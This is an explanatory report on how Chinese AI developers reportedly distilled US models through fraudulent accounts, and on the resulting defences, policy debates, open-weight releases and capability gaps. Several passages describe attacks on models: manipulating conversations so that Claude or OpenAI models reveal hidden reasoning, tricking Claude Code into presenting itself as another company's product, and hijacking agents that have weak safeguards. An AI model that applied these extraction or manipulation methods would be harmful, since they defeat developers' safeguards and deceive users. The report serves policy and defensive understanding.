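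A copier can also use the rival's model to grade the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that almost any model can check a sum, but only a strong one can judge whether an agent has moved a large program to another programming language without breaking anything. A long training run may need millions of judgements, but the copier can buy a smaller set and use it to train its own grader.

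Finally, the copier can ask the rival's model for new tasks. It can reuse each task in later runs, and it doesn't need the rival's solution if the task comes with a reliable grader. According to CNAS, copiers also use US models to remove errors and duplicates from data they already have.

### What copying cannot supply

Distillation does not give the copier the rival's model, so the copier needs a capable model of its own to train. Toner notes that stealing a model would require the file of its parameters, which is probably several terabytes for a leading model. The result of distillation depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has, according to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

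Reinforcement learning is also difficult to outsource, because the student has to produce the attempts itself, and Lambert says producing them uses most of the computing power. A rival's attempt may contain steps that the student would almost never take, so training on it is a form of imitation and has the same weaknesses.

One weakness of training on a teacher's trajectories is that the student makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, so the trajectories may not show how to recover from them. A copier can partly solve this by giving the teacher a conversation the student began and recording what the teacher does next. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of feeding conversations between their own models and users to Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of a report by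 The Hacker News.

Training on more data from a better model can make the student model worse. Lambert says researchers have seen this many times and cannot easily predict it, so using another model's outputs well takes separate research. But a student can also outperform its teacher. Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that to good distillation inside Anthropic.

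### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
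| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading with rubrics, rewording politically sensitive queries |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests MiniMax's system for collecting data didn't depend on any particular teacher model. It also means a competitor can quickly use each improvement Anthropic sells to customers to collect better training data.

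Anthropic accused only one of the three companies, Moonshot, of targeting computer use. Later in the campaign, Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic linked the campaign to Moonshot because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics and write out the reasoning that might have led to an existing answer. The 150,000 exchanges were few for either purpose. A training run with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks per round needs 16,000 grades a round, so 150,000 would cover about nine rounds. Lambert considers it very unlikely that Claude was grading a live training run, and thinks a small team was experimenting.

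Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, it describes five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges, about 12 times the February figure. The campaigns mostly targeted Claude's reasoning, along with its abilities in agent work, tool use, coding and data analysis.

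Anthropic attributed about three-quarters of these exchanges to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts the number at 151 million between May and July, from more than 3,500 accounts, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 700 in the February campaigns.

According to ClawBeat, some developers bought transcripts of other people's Claude sessions, and some secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. If so, programmers who thought they were using a Chinese model may have sent their employers' code to Anthropic, and the Chinese model's developer may have kept the replies as training data.

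The US government made its own accusations in the same month. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking data from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The agencies say that Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun copied software engineering or coding abilities, and that DeepSeek and StepFun copied agentic functions. They also list mathematics, legal work and customer-service dialogue among the targets. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They say MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

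Parts of the advisory are imprecise. The agencies say DeepSeek copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Several of those models came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so they could not have contributed to the original R1, though DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only in August and September. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These problems don't undermine the general accusation, which several companies have made independently, but they make the advisory a poor guide to which model contributed what.

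Chinese researchers describe some distillation openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

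Reuters found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialists to prepare the data. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to copy American models. The published projects are small compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes. They are good evidence that Chinese developers know how to distil US models, but weak evidence of how much the leading developers rely on it.

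### How much copying explains

The three US agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale shows only that the companies thought the data was worth its cost. It doesn't show how good their models would have been without it.

CNAS considers distillation a serious threat but says nobody outside these companies can measure its effect directly, because a researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and has access to neither the model nor the data. At full scale, the experiment would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

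Estimates of the amount of data copied vary widely. Lambert put the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a model his institute built, came to about 20 billion tokens. He concluded that the copied data could meaningfully improve a model.

The token total depends on what Anthropic counts as an exchange. If an exchange is one agent step of 500 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contain only 6.5 billion tokens of new output, a small fraction of Lambert's estimate. They would still make up 260,000 trajectories of 50 steps each, 20 times as many as the OpenSWE team used. On either count, MiniMax had enough data to improve a coding agent.

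Lambert nevertheless doubted that distillation was crucial to the abilities of these companies' models, mainly because the best models now require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company has to do itself. Toner similarly testified in April that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She considers several other factors at least as important, including innovation by Chinese researchers and other kinds of theft.

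Two things have weakened that case. Lambert and Toner wrote before Anthropic disclosed the much larger campaigns of the summer. Imitation also produced nearly all of NorthCUA-Pro's gains on everyday desktop tasks, so a company with enough good trajectories may need relatively little reinforcement learning to do well on short tasks.

CNAS adds that China has few companies selling expert data and training environments, so Chinese developers may get this material from US models. They may also build it themselves, as DeepSeek and Moonshot describe in their technical reports. Chinese models come closer to US ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that this would happen whether developers copied coding skills or put most of their effort into coding.

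The best new evidence is a delay at Z.AI after copying became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Z.AI was relying on fresh data from US models for its most ambitious release. But this is one anonymous account of one delay, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters can be late for many reasons. Z.AI also released a smaller new model, GLM-5.4, in November.

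Officials and industry sources also disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

When US officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific commitments. Distillation is a standard technique, but the US complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use.

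Critics also accuse US developers of a double standard, because those companies trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing and code, usually without asking. Lambert makes the related point that many groups outside China also train on data from models they don't own. These arguments are relevant to whether the practice is fair and whether governments should punish it, but not to how much it improved the models.

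Everyone making these estimates has some interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip sales to China. Lambert uses synthetic data to build open models. The evidence suggests that copying gave Chinese developers substantial help with coding and tool use, but it does not establish that copying was the main cause of their progress.

### Defences and their costs

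Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new defenses have cut the amount of data harvested in such attacks by 90 to 99%. Anthropic cites safety as one reason for the effort, because companies have released distilled models without comparable safeguards.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the 90% figure refers to reasoning tokens. The total material a copier can use falls by less than that, because the agent's actions remain visible. Anthropic also cannot count copying that it fails to detect. Even if Alibaba's 151 million exchanges in three months fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as in all the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February.

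Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, which are models that look for attempts to extract reasoning, and uses other systems to look for coordinated behaviour across accounts. It has reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

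Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the change that affects ordinary developers most. Claude's reasoning reaches customers in encrypted blocks, which their software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it was. Some people copying Claude had found ways to manipulate a conversation so that the model revealed the blocks' contents. Anthropic now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block are unchanged, and returns an error if they are not.

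Honest developers also change earlier parts of a conversation, such as when a harness replaces old messages with a summary, inserts a reminder, or adds a tool halfway through a job. Their software now has to make these changes with Anthropic's own methods or discard the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that discarding it can make the model write significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. The rule covers all customers who connect their own software to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it covers only accounts created since 31 August.

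Anthropic has already adapted Claude Code, so its users don't have to change anything. Companies that build their own harnesses have to do the extra work, and some of them compete with Claude Code. This gives Anthropic's product a small advantage, though nothing suggests that Anthropic intended it.

Attempts to block copying can also block honest customers. Anthropic says its extraction classifier has an error rate below 0.1%. If that is the rate per request and errors are independent, up to about 5% of honest 50-step jobs could have at least one request blocked. Errors probably cluster in particular kinds of work, so a few customers would see nearly all of them. Anthropic also loses revenue when it blocks copiers, because they are paying customers. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic.

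OpenAI has had similar problems. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an effort since early July to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The people responsible manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described the company's defences. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests cover only the attacks OpenAI thought of, and copiers will look for others.

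O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong. But customers could not see the exact reasoning before these changes either, so blocking extraction takes little from them. His objection is stronger against hiding the reasoning at all, because a company whose agent deletes the wrong files could learn why much more easily if it could read the full record.

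It is unclear how well hiding a model's reasoning protects it from being copied. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of defences stop too early, right after the student model has learned to imitate. A real copier would continue with reinforcement learning, and some defences that look effective before this stage fail after it. Using data that is easy to obtain from current commercial models, Javaheri and colleagues improved reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden reasoning.

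On this evidence, the gap between 80.4% and 71.8% in Anthropic's test could shrink once the weaker student practised on its own. In an OpenAI test on coding and defensive security work, exact reasoning still gave better results than summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible if the advantage fades only with more training. In that case, hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent copying but makes it take more computing power, which hinders companies with little of it the most.

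A single request from a copier can look exactly like a programmer's, and Javaheri and colleagues think defences that look at many requests together may work better. But CNAS notes that a copier can reach the same model through its developer and several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of the traffic. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer.

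The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would receive worse answers without knowing it, and an agent might put them into working software. If the customer were blocked instead, they would at least receive an error message.

### US policy

The US government first acted publicly in April 2026, when the White House science office accused foreign groups based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the government to share information with US developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign groups accountable. It imposes no penalties. The State Department reportedly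 told diplomats the next day to warn other governments about the practice, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill, which still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate, would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the government would determine which foreign companies had carried out such campaigns, and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts.
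2. It would publish their names and report to Congress.
3. Officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.
4. The president could also freeze their property in the United States, but would not have to.

The Just Security article supports leaving sanctions optional, because the government can then offer not to impose them if a company stops. It also acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular company, and says that establishing this could be one of the most useful results of the assessment. Evidence about each company would be a better basis for penalties than the agencies' general claim about six companies.

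US developers need to exchange details of suspicious accounts quickly, but their lawyers worry that antitrust regulators might object. Just Security proposes a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like the 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity information.

Toner warned senators against focusing only on distillation. She said that blocking it too aggressively could create barriers for legitimate customers and make US companies less competitive. Attention to distillation could also draw resources away from defending against hacking and insider theft. She preferred measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse.

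Limits on chip sales could both hinder copying and encourage it. Anthropic argues that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so the accusations strengthen the case for restricting them. Lambert considers access to US models a substitute for chips that is much easier to obtain, so tighter restrictions would also give developers more reason to copy. Both can be true, because copying reduces the computing needed to generate training data, but developers still need chips to train on that data. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely.

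Sanctions would also affect US companies. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would face difficult legal questions. Penalties against named developers might also come too late to stop the copied abilities from spreading, because other Chinese developers can learn from the models and methods the named developers publish.

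## Open weights, published methods and shared suppliers

A company can acquire a competitor's agent abilities without fraudulent accounts. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many also publish papers on how they train agents, and suppliers of training tasks often sell to several developers. A downloaded model can perform agent tasks without further training, but a paper or a set of tasks helps only a company with the staff and computing power to train its own model.

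### Kimi K3.1 Pro becomes a download

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, at first only through its own apps and paid API. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, released in July, with substantially more compute spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half those of Opus 5.5.

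Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after having the model to itself for 12 days. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that companies can download the weights from Hugging Face and run the model independently. Other companies can now host it, or train it further on their own tasks, without repeating the reinforcement learning that Moonshot paid for. Moonshot can no longer withdraw the model or control what others train it to do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the training before the release.

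Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few companies can run it themselves. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Most customers will therefore rent the model from a cloud company. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes early negotiations with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, in which Moonshot sought up to 30% of the revenue from services that use K3.

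US officials say Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Claude Fable, but Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. If the officials are right, companies that use K3's open weights get some of Claude's abilities without training on Claude's outputs themselves.

### A coding product with a borrowed base

In March 2026, the coding tool Cursor launched its own model, Composer 2. According to an update to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor had a strong reason to want its own model because it buys models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding agents, which leaves it little freedom to set prices.

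The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes what Cursor did with the weights:

1. It continued pre-training on data that was mostly code. It did most of this with passages of about 32,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 256,000 so that the model could handle long sessions.
2. It added a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.
3. It trained the model with reinforcement learning in realistic Cursor sessions.

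Cursor also tested the plan on a second Chinese model, Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-Coder. It gave the model three amounts of extra pre-training and found that the benefits carried over to reinforcement learning. An open-weight model can therefore save a developer money on experiments even if it never goes into a product.

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi weights as Composer 2, so its gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 61.7% to 69.3%, must come from Cursor's own work. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.4% on the benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 to Cursor's additional training. By that count, starting from Moonshot's weights saved Cursor only about 15% of the total computing, but it also spared the company the time and risk of designing and pre-training a large model from scratch.

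Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Moonshot's open weights, is available only in Cursor's own product. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. It may soon no longer need the Moonshot weights that it used to enter the market for coding models.

### Papers, environments and standards

Published methods spread more slowly than weights because each reader has to repeat the training. Other developers now use DeepSeek's GRPO or variants of it. Moonshot has explained how it trains an agent to delegate, and the OpenSWE team has released the system that builds its coding environments.

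Most papers leave out the training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A competitor can copy the order of the training stages from Cursor's report, but the report omits the data for the extra pre-training and fine-tuning, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists as undisclosed.

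Some environments are public too. Barber and Denain describe a hub run by the start-up Prime Intellect, which pays bounties to people who build environments for it. Some of these environments use Model Context Protocol servers, and others recreate well-known benchmarks. Training on the recreated benchmarks may improve a model's test scores more than its usefulness.

Shared standards make it easy to replace one model with another, though they don't make a model more capable. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release with a command he had written for any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. He only had to supply a web address, a key and the model's name. The Model Context Protocol standardizes how models connect to tools, so a connector that a company built for Claude can also work with a rival's agent.

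### Suppliers with customers on both sides

US data companies sell to both American and Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. Some of that money goes to reinforcement learning environments, but nobody has published a separate figure for them. King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026) names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as companies that reportedly have Chinese customers. None of the four responded to King's newspaper.

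A shared task helps the leading developer more than a follower. Suppose the leader's model solves a task in 20% of attempts and the follower's in 0.5%. In 64 attempts, the leader's model is almost certain to produce both successes and failures to learn from, while the follower's has only a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. The follower does benefit from earlier customers' complaints, because a supplier that has repaired a grader for one developer can sell the repaired version to the next.

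American critics want the sales to stop. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the government can stop them under existing law. Representative Michael McCaul told King that suppliers should have to choose between US government contracts and Chinese customers with military links. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor, have criticised its Chinese business, and that Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that it helps customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

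A ban would probably have less effect each year, because China is developing its own suppliers. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba and Tencent among the reported investors.

According to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), some suppliers label the first 5% of an order carefully and pad out the rest. In response, developers train models with and without each supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data does not help. The article puts China's budget for the most advanced data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million. That is hard to reconcile with $500 million going to US companies alone, unless much of the American work is simpler labelling or the Chinese figure excludes foreign suppliers.

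### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models as the number of days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well to the release of the open model's weights. Scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

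| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These are the lag's smallest values, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

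Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September, Mozilla put the average gap between open and closed models on that index at about four months. Epoch's January estimate of seven months, cited by Mahmood (2026) in testimony to Congress, measures something slightly different, the average lag of Chinese models behind US ones since 2023. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model lags further behind in cybersecurity than the general index suggests.

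Mozilla's own estimate is the most relevant to agents. It uses data from METR on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Open models trailed by about 4.4 months, while the length of task that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. The ratio between the two is therefore

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When an open model can manage a seven-hour task, the best closed model can manage one of about 12 hours. If closed models instead doubled their task length every three months and open models stayed the same number of months behind, the best closed model could manage tasks about 2.8 times as long as an open model could.

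CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached the longest estimate. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

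Two of CAISI's coding tests of V4 help explain why estimates of the lag differ so much. V4 is no longer the best open model, though, and only some of CAISI's tests involve agents.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, in which agents must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

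### Why benchmarks can hide part of the gap

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers tend to publish their best scores, so comparisons based on each company's own numbers will usually make the follower look closer to the leader than it is.

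Developers can also buy training data that raises their benchmark scores. Huxiu's article on the data trade describes suppliers that build difficult benchmarks and then sell developers training tasks from the same source, or that reword test questions for developers to train on. A model trained this way may improve more on the test than on a customer's job. American models have also learned benchmark answers, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, so this practice affects the size of the gap only if followers do it more.

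Leading models score closer together on older tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that it is a mistake to compare models from different years on a single set. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on its main index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, puts the same model in the low 40s on version 5 of that index. The scores differ because the tests changed.

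Small differences in reliability between agents grow over long jobs. Suppose one agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and a weaker one completes 80%. If a day's work consists of eight such tasks and all must succeed, the stronger agent gets through 43% of days without a failure and the weaker one 17%. Real agents can sometimes repair their mistakes, which would narrow the difference if both were equally good at it.

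Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) provides good evidence on the other side, from a fully private benchmark in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs from thousands of input files. Kimi K3 met 51% of the grading criteria, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and leaked answers cannot explain that result. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the remaining gap was in speed and cost.

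Customers also use these models for paid work. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow fast, whereas almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek-R1. Being a few months behind the leading models matters little for a job that last spring's best model could already do.

Predictions that the gap will close have a poor record so far. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. He doubted this projection because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using a different index.

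### Attempts to slow the spread

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China write in a joint report that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. They also write that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Limiting access would conflict with that aim.

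Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and no government restriction prevented it. If Beijing barred Chinese companies from publishing the weights of later models but let them keep selling access, foreign customers could still use those models through the companies' own services, but could not run them privately or build something like Composer on them.

The argument in Washington is about whether Americans should use Chinese weights at all. The two House committees found that US companies already use these models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed models. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They warn that models are harder to trace than that equipment because companies can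 adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also say some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The comparison with Huawei has limits. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer disappears, while a customer of a closed model can lose access suddenly. The company depends on the developer only for new versions. Cursor's plan to train its own model suggests that a well-funded company can escape that dependence too, though a smaller one might find it much harder.

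Mozilla, which has long promoted open software, argues for openness by pointing to users whom large developers have little reason to serve. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Companies also have a practical reason to run agents on open-weight models. An agent may read a company's source code, email and customer records, and a company that hosts the model itself does not have to send these to anyone else.

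Mozilla says Washington debated banning open models in the summer and decided against it. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he supported open-source AI but threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that copy US models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, worries that the American strategy of leading with the most capable models could lose ground to cheaper open ones.

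The House committees' first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative, and US companies have begun to do so. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, eleven days after the date on the committees' report. Lambert says Amazon's chief executive had described customers who want control of a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China. Ergo's licence includes revenue sharing and acceptable-use rules, and Lambert thinks it is still unclear whether such licences earn their developers much. On Raschka's index, Ergo is about three months of progress behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

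## Misuse and hijacking of agents with weaker safeguards

A developer that catches up with its rivals in coding usually gains much of their hacking ability too, but it may not add the same safeguards. If it doesn't, people can use its agents to attack other people's systems. Weak safeguards also put honest users at risk, because an outsider may be able to take control of a user's agent while it is working.

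### Why coding skill becomes hacking skill

Many security flaws are ordinary bugs. In the Django task, the validators accepted a username that they should have rejected. To repair such a bug, an agent must find the faulty code, run the program with an input that triggers the fault and study what happens. An agent attacking software does much of the same work, then looks for a way to exploit the fault. Both jobs require reading unfamiliar code, working at a command line and continuing after failed attempts.

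Coding ability and the ability to exploit software flaws rise together in test results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on PortBench, its own coding test, and on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can.

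| Model | PortBench | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 21.4% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests. But stronger models tend to be better at almost everything, so the table doesn't show that learning to code makes a model better at hacking.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the text and reinforcement learning environments it used for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding. The model still scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, according to Constantin. Since the extra training largely left out hacking, most of the gain of nearly 48 points probably came from greater skill with software in general.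 K3 may already have contained a good deal of security knowledge that it couldn't apply over many steps. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material.

### What Moonshot managed to hold back

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". To measure the effect of removing the data, it also trained an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. The released model scored 9.5 points lower, losing about a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain over K3. Percentage points understate the effect when scores are this high. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and on an odds scale like the one CAISI uses, filtering removed about 27% of the gain.

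According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who found K3.1 Pro too limited could download DeepSeek's model instead, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless other developers of open models show it too.

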